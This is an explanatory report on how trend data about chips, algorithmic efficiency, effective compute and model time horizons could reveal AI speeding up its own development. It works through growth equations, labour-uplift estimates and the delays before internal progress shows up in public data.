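# How trend data on chips, algorithms and capabilities would show AI speeding up its own development

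## The feedback loop and the trends it could bend

Self-acceleration in artificial intelligence (AI) is a rise in the rate of AI progress that AI itself causes by helping to produce the algorithms, chips or other inputs to AI. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in the mid-1960s that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This was speculation for a long time, but the leading AI companies now use their best models, often before the public has access to them, to help build the next ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers see this as the start of the feedback loop Good described, while others see an improvement in tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming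 languages.

A feedback loop strong enough to matter should show up in figures that people already collect. Several measures of AI progress have followed fairly steady trends for years, and those trends would grow steeper if AI were speeding up the work behind them. But trends can grow steeper for other reasons too.

### How researchers and chips produce AI progress

Progress comes from two streams of work. In one, researchers look for better methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into proposing and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The experiments use a great deal of computing power, known as experiment compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of the computing OpenAI devoted to research and development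 in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model.

This stream yields algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Cunningham and colleagues define it inversely, by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match its skill at predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. Other estimates they collect range from 3 times a year for the main phase of training to 10 times a year for the whole process.

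The second stream is money and hardware. A company gets more training compute by spending more on chips or by buying chips with better price-performance (computing operations per second per dollar). Training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need only half the compute for the same result, its effective compute is four times as large. With training compute growing 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 13.5 times a year. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra used the measure in a 2020 report on when AI might match the human brain, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, and later models added the automation of AI research to the same framework. The measure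 is a convenient approximation that assumes a better algorithm is worth the same at every scale, and Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that it isn't. One study they cite found gains of about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest.

### Where AI comes back in as an input

Research code is the clearest example. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks that figure overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and ignores quality. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, so, as Kwa (2026) points out, an eightfold increase in code does not imply that research output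 grew as much.

Models also run experiments. Anthropic gave agents built on Claude an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how far they closed the gap between a poor result and an ideal one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

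Companies also use language models at very large scale to filter training data and to grade answers. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, one employee of a leading company reported using AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, which are simulated tasks on which a future model learns by trial and error. The employee could not have made nearly as many alone.

AI can rewrite kernels, the small low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. Anthropic runs a related test on each new model, asking it to make the training code for a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But such gains can run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a kernel already reaches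 50% of its possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. If AI helps mostly with tasks like these, progress would speed up briefly and then stall.

The last entry point is chip design, which feeds back into AI progress more slowly than software. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) separates a loop through software from one through chip technology and another through chip production, where robots would have to build factories. A developer can apply a better algorithm to the next training run almost at once, but a better chip design takes substantial time to reach production at scale. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives this difference as its reason for concentrating on software.

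Better models also bring in revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues rightly count this as a feedback loop, but AI does none of the design or research in it; customers and investors pay for more chips. The resulting growth should therefore be counted as an effect of rising investment, not as AI speeding up its own development.

### Doubling time, slope and residual

A quantity that grows by the same factor each year grows exponentially and has a constant doubling time. On an ordinary graph, it curves upward more and more steeply. On a logarithmic plot, where each equal step up the vertical axis represents a doubling, it forms a straight line. The slope of that line is the number of doublings per year, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

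A small series shows how this works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Anthropic's article gives the time horizons of three of its own models, roughly a year apart. The table expresses each time horizon as a number of doublings from one minute and compares these numbers with their best-fit straight line.

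| Date | Model | Time horizon | Doublings above one minute | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | 4 minutes | 2.00 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| March 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90 minutes | 6.49 | 5.99 | +0.50 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 9.49 | 9.74 | −0.25 |

On the fitted line, time horizons double 3.75 times a year, or once every 3.2 months. A model's residual is the gap between its observed time horizon and the line. Sonnet 3.7's residual is half a doubling, so its time horizon was about 40% longer than the trend implies.

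Suppose someone suspects a trend break, a date at which the slope changes, in March 2025. The first year had 4.49 doublings and the second had exactly 3, so the doubling time rose from 2.7 months to 4. The slope ratio, which is the slope after the break divided by the slope before it, is 0.67, meaning that progress slowed on these three points.

Yet Anthropic's article cites them as part of its evidence that progress is speeding up and that the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. The seven-month figure is METR's, from a fit to models released between 2019 and 2025. The two conclusions don't really contradict each other, because three models from one company are too few to support either. But the choice of models and starting date can determine whether a trend seems to speed up or slow down. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times a year, compared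 with 8 times for a four-month one.

When growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the line curves upward even on a logarithmic plot. World population grew this way for a while. By Forethought's figures, it doubled from 800 million to 1.6 billion in the 140 years after 1760, then doubled again in 60 years and again in 40.

### What else could make the line steeper

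The usual name for AI improving AI, "recursive self-improvement", is not much use for measurement because its definition varies. Some people apply it to any feedback from models to their successors, while others, as METR (2026) found in a survey of definitions, reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that develops itself with no human help. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stayed constant. Self-acceleration is a weaker condition, which requires only that the rate of progress rises and that AI's contribution is a cause of the rise.

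The threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy has the same two parts. Progress must be twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research, not growth in compute or other inputs, must plausibly account for the change, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR examined the company in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that it was progressing at roughly twice its previous pace, tentatively attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

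The second part of the test is the hard one, because at least three other things can steepen a trend.

Noise can also look like acceleration, and it is probably the explanation people forget most often. Models come out at irregular intervals, and some are better than the trend and some worse, so two good ones in a row can look like a bend. Claude Mythos Preview seemed a large jump when it appeared, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged it too early to tell whether progress had sped up, since one model is one data point. Measurement adds error too. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because the model was near the limit of what the existing tasks could measure.

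Money and compute may also have grown faster. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that even the steady seven-month doubling of time horizons owes a lot to exponential growth in compute over the same years, and Todd raises the possibility that Mythos Preview reflects an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. Effective compute alone cannot show whether compute or algorithms caused an acceleration. At the earlier growth rates of 4.5 times a year for training compute and 3 times for algorithms, effective compute grows 13.5 times a year. If companies double the growth rate of training compute to 9, effective compute grows 27 times a year, and its line on a logarithmic plot becomes about 27% steeper. The line steepens by the same amount if AI instead helps researchers double the rate for algorithms to 6.

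The remaining rival explanation is a one-off change of method. Around 2024 developers began putting much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data, estimates that time horizons are growing by a factor of about 10 a year, up from about 3 before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A company can multiply a small budget item many times over in a year or two, but once that item is a large part of the budget, it can grow no faster than the budget does. After such a change of method, progress returns to its old rate, but models stay better than the old trend would have made them. For a year or two, while the gain is still coming in, it is very hard to tell from self-acceleration.

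### The "3X acceleration" of the 2025 pilot

Even without the question of cause, "three times faster" takes some work to define. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do so in 2025 for a pilot study with eight people experienced in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines the "3X" event as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

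At 13.5 times a year, effective compute grows about 180-fold in two years and about six million-fold in six. A 3X acceleration would fit those six years of growth into two, so the two-year increase would be far more than three times as large.

METR defined growth in effective compute between an earlier model and a later one through a thought experiment. The growth is how many times more compute a team would need to match the later model, given the algorithms of the earlier date and about three months to adapt them to larger scale. Nobody can run that experiment when the increase is a factor of millions, and "match" is hard to define when the two models differ so much that no single test suits both. Earlier work had compared models by how well they predict text, which misses improvements made after the main training phase, such as training a model to reason at length. METR and the institute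 instead imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value.

Even so, METR saw signs that participants had read the question in different ways. The AI experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work people can do, while the superforecasters were split on that. This is probably because the acceleration was defined by an amount of effective compute, so each reader had to work out what a model with that much could do. METR's plainer wording may not have helped. It described the event as the past three years of improvement, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, repeated every year, which uses a different base period and a much more impressionistic measure. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

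The definition also doesn't specify a cause. A tripling caused purely by spending would count. However, both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and they expected the fastest gains in improvements made after main training.

### The series that exist

Four kinds of data could show AI speeding up its own development, and each has a different limitation. Hardware series, such as the price-performance of chips, could reveal AI's help with chip design, but only after new designs have gone through manufacturing. Algorithmic efficiency is closest to the work AI already does, but estimating it requires knowing how much compute went into each model, and Cunningham and colleagues found such figures scarce for models since 2024. Small public contests partly make up for this. METR's *Notes* include a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model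 as fast as possible, that separates improvements made by people from those made by AI agents. Capability measures reflect everything that makes models better, so they cannot separate the effects of algorithms from those of compute. The main ones are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Separating those effects requires data on inputs inside companies. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the number of researchers, the division of compute between uses and the share of research spending that goes on capital. Companies publish little of this, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing companies use to run AI models for research, one of the most informative quantities.

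## What growth pattern the loop predicts

AI makes researchers more productive, but as a result they use up the easier discoveries sooner, so the next ones take more work. A simple model of research combines these opposing effects, and some of its predictions are counterintuitive.

### An equation for software progress

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With labour uplift (the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' useful output) and experiment compute added, it becomes:

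growth rate of A = k × (U × L)^a × E^b × A^(−φ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples below |
|---|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency | Quadruples each year before AI helps |
| U | Labour uplift | 1 before AI helps |
| L | Number of researchers | Doubles each year |
| E | Experiment compute | Triples each year |
| a, b | How strongly the pace responds to labour and to experiment compute | 0.5 each |
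| φ (phi) | How quickly ideas get harder to find | 0.65 |
| k | A constant that sets the scale | Cancels out |

The values are round numbers close to published estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold annual growth in the staff of leading AI companies, and Kwa puts compute growth at threefold a year. If training compute and software efficiency each quadruple every year, effective compute grows 16-fold a year. It therefore doubles every three months, with half of the doublings coming from software.

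With exponents of 0.5 on labour and experiment compute, quadrupling either one doubles the pace of software progress. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas form. It assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for a shortage of compute, which is probably reasonable for modest changes but doubtful for enormous ones.

The last term, A^(−φ), represents discoveries getting harder to find. With φ at 0.65, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 36% unless research inputs rise to compensate. In the example, labour and experiment compute together raise total research input 2.45-fold a year, or 1.29 doublings, while algorithmic efficiency doubles twice a year. The two effects cancel, keeping the growth rate constant, when φ is 1.29 divided by 2, or about 0.65.

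Steady exponential progress already depends on exponentially growing inputs. In the model, a company that froze its staff and its experiment compute would see its rate of software progress fall by nearly half within a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states the general result that, in models of this type, a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth.

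### A bump, a steeper line or a curve

Suppose a new AI tool makes every researcher four times as productive overnight and then never improves. Software progress immediately doubles in speed, but researchers reach the harder problems sooner, so the speed-up wears off. Progress is 47% faster than before the tool after six months, 26% faster after a year, and 9% faster after two years. On a logarithmic plot, the line steepens and then bends back until it runs parallel to its old path. The gain is permanent but modest, leaving effective compute about four and a half months ahead of where it would have been. A one-off change of method, such as the move to reinforcement learning, would produce the same shape.

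If uplift doubles every year, the trend line steepens once and then keeps its new slope, even though researchers become 2, then 4, then 8 times as productive. The yearly doubling of uplift adds half a doubling a year to research input, raising its growth from 1.29 doublings a year to 1.79. Software progress settles at 39% above its old speed, because at that speed ideas get harder exactly as fast as the inputs grow. The doubling time of effective compute falls from 3 months to 2.5 and stays there, however large uplift becomes.

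The last possibility is the full loop, in which uplift depends on how capable the models are. Better models speed up research, which brings the next models sooner. If uplift doubles whenever effective compute quadruples, the doubling time falls from 3 months to 2.3 after one year and to just under 2 after two years, by which time uplift has reached about 37. The doubling time then approaches a floor of about 1.8 months, because each turn of the loop adds less than the turn before it. Growth therefore doesn't run away, though the first two years of data might suggest that it will.

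The floor on doubling times disappears only if uplift responds much more strongly to effective compute. In this example, each doubling of effective compute would have to multiply uplift by more than 2.4. Doubling times would then keep shrinking and the curve would reach infinity at a finite date, so the equation must stop applying before then. A few years of shrinking doubling times are therefore weaker evidence of runaway growth than they appear, because they fit a loop that is settling at a new speed about as well.

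### When a feedback loop accelerates

A feedback loop does not by itself make growth accelerate, as an example from Forethought shows. In the example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, 2 of which go back in as new input, so inputs grow by 1%. If input later reaches 400 units and output reaches 40, 4 units go back in and growth is still 1%. If the 400 units instead produce 80 units of output, 8 go back in and growth rises to 2%.

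Forethought's test is r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the test to a toy case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes only 3 papers, it lasts 1.5 months. If each later doubling also takes 75% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than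 twice as many papers as the one before.

Under the same test, the growth equation predicts that progress will slow if better software makes AI researchers more numerous but not better at their jobs. With the values in the table, doubling all research input yields about 1.55 doublings of efficiency, so r appears to be well above 1. That figure assumes that experiment compute doubles too, but the software loop does not supply more of it. If efficiency doubles, a fully automated company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Because labour has an exponent of only 0.5, research input then rises by half a doubling, which is less than the 0.65 of a doubling needed to keep up the pace.

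Much of the disagreement over runaway software progress is about that shortfall. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find the evidence on experiment compute mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not sustain an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at full scale, though researchers already extrapolate some results from very small scales. Forethought put the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, and estimates of r from past data fall on both sides of 1.

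*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that smarter models raise the limit on what automated research can achieve but do not increase the number of automated researchers. Efficiency gains increase that number, so they work like population growth. By this argument, a company whose models became more capable but no cheaper to run could not sustain an acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in units that companies could measure. On their calibration, progress becomes self-sustaining if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain has been only about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. Both figures are uncertain because they rest on engineers' reports of how much AI raises their productivity.

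The loop can weaken as algorithms such as kernels get close to their limits, and also when AI improves some parts of training much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" in the second case. If training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that part ends up needing no compute. Doubling times might shorten during the spurt and then return to their old length.

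Full automation would bring an initial jump in the pace of progress as well as a feedback loop. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates this jump separately, at 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace of software progress, with a median of 8. Whether progress then speeds up further or slows down depends on r, which could be below 1 even if the jump is very large.

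### From faster researchers to faster progress

Effective compute also grows because companies buy more chips, and faster researchers don't directly speed up those purchases. The progress multiplier, the factor by which AI raises the overall rate of progress, is therefore smaller than the multiplier on software progress. If software accounts for a share s of overall progress and software progress becomes m times as fast, the overall multiplier is s × m + (1 − s).

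The total doubles when m = 1 + 1/s, which is 3 if software supplies half of progress and 2.5 if it supplies two thirds. With an exponent of 0.5 on labour, researchers need to be about 6 to 9 times as productive, because the required increase is m².

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, does the same calculation with slightly different numbers. It assumes that the speed of software progress scales with labour to the power of 0.55, and that software accounts for two thirds of overall progress. Four times the labour then makes software progress 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress would take about 5.3 times the labour. Redwood considers exponents as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the results depend heavily on which exponent is used.

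| Exponent on labour | Uplift needed to double progress if software is half of it | If software is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

The table helps explain why published conversions differ so much. Kwa's figure of about 3.5 is lower than Redwood's because it is the uplift that doubles research progress before any allowance for growth in training compute. In the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the required uplift is about 8, according to Redwood. Anthropic, which reported fourfold productivity gains from Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood doubts this, and thinks a 40-fold uplift would do far more than double progress. An exponent of 0.3 gives a requirement of about 40 when software is half of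 progress, so Anthropic's estimate isn't absurd, but it is at the pessimistic edge of Redwood's range. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's survey measured the same kind of uplift.

Uplift here means what Redwood calls serial labour acceleration. An uplift of 4 is as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, across meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Hiring four times as many people would be less useful, since they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. The growth equation multiplies U by L as if the two were interchangeable, so it overstates the value of hiring.

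Under this conversion, a modest-looking progress multiplier implies a very large change inside a company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times. With an exponent of 0.5, that speedup requires a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 6.

### Why the uplift has to keep rising

Cotra's version of the calculation starts from the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. She reasons that software progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total rate of progress. She then widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. She gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so she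 squares those numbers to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Doubling the speed of software progress would make total progress only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, so the lower figure of 4 is better understood as allowing for an AI-driven speed-up of less than double.

Cotra argues that an uplift of 4 to 9 is enough only at the start. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas faster, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply a growing share of the labour to hold the new pace. She guesses that after several months of accelerated progress, the necessary uplift may be about 10, which she notes is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. How much of the company's acceleration AI caused is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Redwood's equation to argue for a larger role for compute.

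According to the growth equation, research input must grow 2.5 times as fast as before to keep software progress at 2.5 times its old speed. That is 3.2 doublings a year instead of 1.29. Hiring and new chips still supply 1.29, so AI has to supply the other 1.9. With an exponent of 0.5, this requires nearly four doublings of uplift a year, or one every three months. Keeping software progress at three times its old speed requires a doubling every 2.3 months.

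To keep the pace doubled, an uplift of 6 on the day it doubled would therefore have to rise to about 12 after three months and about 90 after a year. A total slope that stayed doubled for a full year would be hard to explain by rising uplift alone. By this calculation, Cotra's 10 is modest unless AI's contribution became large only recently. The result does not depend on the value of φ, but it assumes that progress was steady beforehand and that staff and experiment compute kept growing at their old rates. If experiment compute also started growing faster, AI would need to contribute less.

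### How large uplift must be before the line bends

The same equation shows what an outsider with only the trend line would see. In the table below, AI begins to help in year 0, and uplift doubles every year on the slower path and every six months on the faster one. All other values are the same as before, including training compute that quadruples each year. Each slope ratio is the slope of the effective compute trend divided by its slope before AI began to help.

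| Years since AI began to help | Slower path: uplift | Slower path: slope ratio | Faster path: uplift | Faster path: slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.12 | 4 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.17 | 16 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.19 | 64 | 1.38 |

The slower path would be very hard to pick out on a logarithmic plot. After one year, effective compute is about 20% above the old trend, which itself rises 16-fold in that year. After two years, it is 85% above the trend, a lead of less than three months of ordinary progress. The slope is always less than 20% steeper than the old trend, even once researchers are 8 or 16 times as productive.

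The faster path is easier to see. After a year, when uplift is 4, its slope is about a quarter steeper and effective compute is 50% above the old trend. This increase in slope is only about half of what the simple conversion gives, which is that four times the labour makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. The conversion would hold if the extra labour arrived in a single day, but when it arrives over a year, researchers use up some of the easier ideas along the way.

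So how quickly uplift rises matters more than how high it gets. An uplift of 4 makes the line 27% steeper if it builds up over one year and 17% steeper if it takes two. An uplift of 1.5 steepens the line by at most about 11%, even at the moment it arrives. AI could therefore give real and growing help for years without noticeably bending the line.

### Whether AI's help is already in the trend

Some people take a straight line on a logarithmic plot as a sign that AI is not yet speeding up its own development. A common reply is that researchers have used AI assistants for years, with growing benefit, so the trend already includes the assistants' effect and would be flatter without it.

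The equation partly supports the reply. If uplift had doubled every year in the period a series covers, AI would be responsible for about 28% of the growth in software, but the series would still form a straight line, so the line alone would not show AI's contribution.

But uplift cannot have been doubling forever, because it starts at about 1, when AI is no help. If it is 8 today and has doubled every year, it was 1 three years ago and flat before that. A series that goes back further should bend at about that point. On the slower path, the slope would rise by up to 19% over a couple of years, so the bend might be hard to find. A series that begins after AI became useful would contain no bend, so its straightness would not be evidence for or against the loop.

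The prediction also depends on whether uplift itself or only the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Suppose AI made researchers 1% more productive one year, 2% the next and 4% the year after. The gain doubles every year, but uplift is still just 1.04, and a 4% gain in labour makes overall progress only about 1% faster. The trend line would look the same without an effect that small. If the gain kept doubling, the line would eventually curve upward, whereas exponential growth in uplift itself would produce a straight line.

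A trend line can also stay straight because AI has replaced growth in staff. If a company stops hiring and AI doubles the productivity of its existing researchers every year, the effect in the equation is the same as doubling the staff every year, so the trend continues unchanged. AI would be supplying nearly 40% of the growth in research input, and progress would slow sharply without it. This is not self-acceleration as defined here, because the rate of progress has not risen. But AI's contribution is large, and it can be seen only in figures on the company's staff and compute.

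## How long the effect takes to reach the data

The growth equation contains no delays, so algorithmic efficiency starts growing faster as soon as uplift rises. In a real company, researchers have to adopt the better tool, their results have to go into a new model, and someone has to test that model before outsiders can see any difference. This takes months for software and years for chips. The delays turn a sudden change into a gradual one and limit how early AI could have changed a trend.

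### From one model to the next

A usable model can start helping its makers almost at once. The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are unusually well documented. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage the company's own systems, then opened it to staff on 24 February 2026.

Adoption takes longer when the kind of tool is new. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and Claude's share of the company's merged code took 15 months to pass 80%. Part of that delay came from waiting for better models, so changing work habits accounts for less than 15 months. Staff who already work with agents can switch to a new model within weeks. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, they had used Mythos Preview for five weeks at most, and the median respondent already credited AI with a fourfold gain in output.

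Small experiments take hours or days, but an idea that works on a small model then has to be adapted to a large one. METR's definition of effective compute in its 2025 pilot allowed about three months for that, which is a plausible assumption. A backlog may also delay ideas. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, and that human code review has become a bottleneck.

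The training run adds the next delay. A developer that starts early and trains for longer gets more computing out of its chips, but it has to use older algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. With algorithms improving by a factor of 3 a year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35, the combined improvement is about 4.05 a year, and the limit is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 0.72 years. The length of training runs has been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, though the date is very uncertain. On that trend, the longest runs of mid-2026 took about six months.

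Self-acceleration would shorten this delay. If AI doubled the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, so that efficiency improved 9-fold a year, the longest worthwhile training run would be under five months. Developers can also apply some improvements, such as a better reinforcement learning method, to a model they already have, without waiting for a new main training run.

Staff then use the finished model before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 spent roughly six months inside OpenAI. For GPT-5 it gives only a minimum of three weeks, because METR had access for that long before release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it on 7 April, and then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds Claude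 Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to the models that companies appear to have used before releasing them. It also points out that a company may never release a model.

Scoring new models adds a final delay. When Todd wrote about Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, Epoch's index had no official score for the model, so readers had to rely on outside estimates.

### Chips take years

AI can help design chips, but designing a leading chip commonly takes two years or more. Engineers then send the finished design to the factory (tape-out), where fabrication takes roughly three to five months for the most advanced chips. Packaging and testing then take more than a month. If the first chips have a serious fault, engineers have to correct the design and wait for the factory again. The chips then go into data centres. xAI built its first large data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days, which was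 exceptionally fast.

These steps add up to about three years. Simpler chips can take much less time. Google's engineers took the company's first AI chip, the TPU, from design to use in data centres in 15 months. If AI had begun to give chip designers serious help in February 2025, the resulting chips would have been in use in May 2026 at the TPU's pace, or in early 2028 if they took the usual three years. Price-performance series generally date a chip by its release, so the change would appear in them a few months before the chips were in use in data centres, and models trained on those chips would come later still.

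Software trends should therefore change first, because a better algorithm can be used without building a factory. Chip price-performance should change last. It also improves slowly, by a factor of 1.35 a year, or a doubling every 28 months, so even a large change in slope would take a long time to detect.

Low-level chip software, such as kernels, is harder to place on this timeline. Inside a company it could be among the first things to improve, since an AI agent can rewrite a kernel and time the result within minutes. On one of Anthropic's kernel tests, the best speed-up rose from 252-fold with Claude Opus 4.5 to 399-fold with Mythos Preview, although Opus 4.6, which came between them, reached only 190-fold with the same tools. A faster kernel lets a chip run closer to its theoretical speed but does not reduce the number of operations that training needs, so it does not count as algorithmic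 efficiency. Engineers also have to repeat much of the work for each new generation of chips. Tracking these gains would require a separate series for the share of theoretical speed that companies achieve in training. That series would probably rise after the first software gains and well before price-performance.

AI's help with research is expected to speed up software progress before it speeds up gains in chip price-performance. If price-performance started improving faster while software continued on its old trend, AI's help would be a poor explanation.

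### A sudden rise, seen late and blurred

As an example of the effect of these delays, consider a case where training compute and algorithmic efficiency each quadruple every year, as before. One day uplift jumps to 4, which doubles the speed of software research, and uplift then keeps rising just fast enough to maintain that speed. Without delays, the slope of effective compute would become 1.5 times as steep that day.

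Suppose instead that 20% of the extra discoveries reach a model in internal use after 3 months, 40% after 6 months, 25% after 9 months and 15% after 12 months. These shares are illustrative, chosen to fit the durations above. The average delay is then about 7 months. The quickest discoveries are improvements to reinforcement learning, and the slowest can only be included in a large training run. Release takes another 2 months and scoring 1 more, so public data trail internal data by 3 months.

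| Months since uplift rose | Slope ratio, internal data | Slope ratio, public data | Internal data above old trend at end of period | Public data above old trend at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 3–6 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 7% | 0% |
| 6–9 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 32% | 7% |
| 9–12 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 77% | 32% |
| 12–15 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 151% | 77% |
| 15–18 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 254% | 151% |

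In public data, the jump appears as a bend that takes nine months to complete. Nine months after the jump, the data are only 7% above the old trend, less than two weeks of ordinary progress. Someone fitting a break to the public series would probably date it to around the end of the first year, although the cause came at the beginning.

The same delays slow the full loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. With an average delay of seven months, the loop completes fewer than two cycles a year, so doubling times would fall more slowly than the equation alone implies.

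If companies keep holding models back for three months, public data also falls further behind internal models as progress speeds up. Before the jump, effective compute doubles every three months, so internal models are ahead of what the public can measure by a factor of 2. At the new pace, they are ahead by a factor of 2.8.

A changing delay distorts the data more than a fixed one, because it alters the slope that outsiders see. Suppose a company lengthens its release delay by three months over a year. The public then sees only nine months' worth of progress in that year, and a true slope ratio of 1.5 looks like 1.13. This could easily happen. In 2025 an OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level on the problems of a leading mathematics competition, but the public would not get it for months, as Acharya and Delaney noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear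 answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected public release. One reason they gave was that such models could speed up their owner's research.

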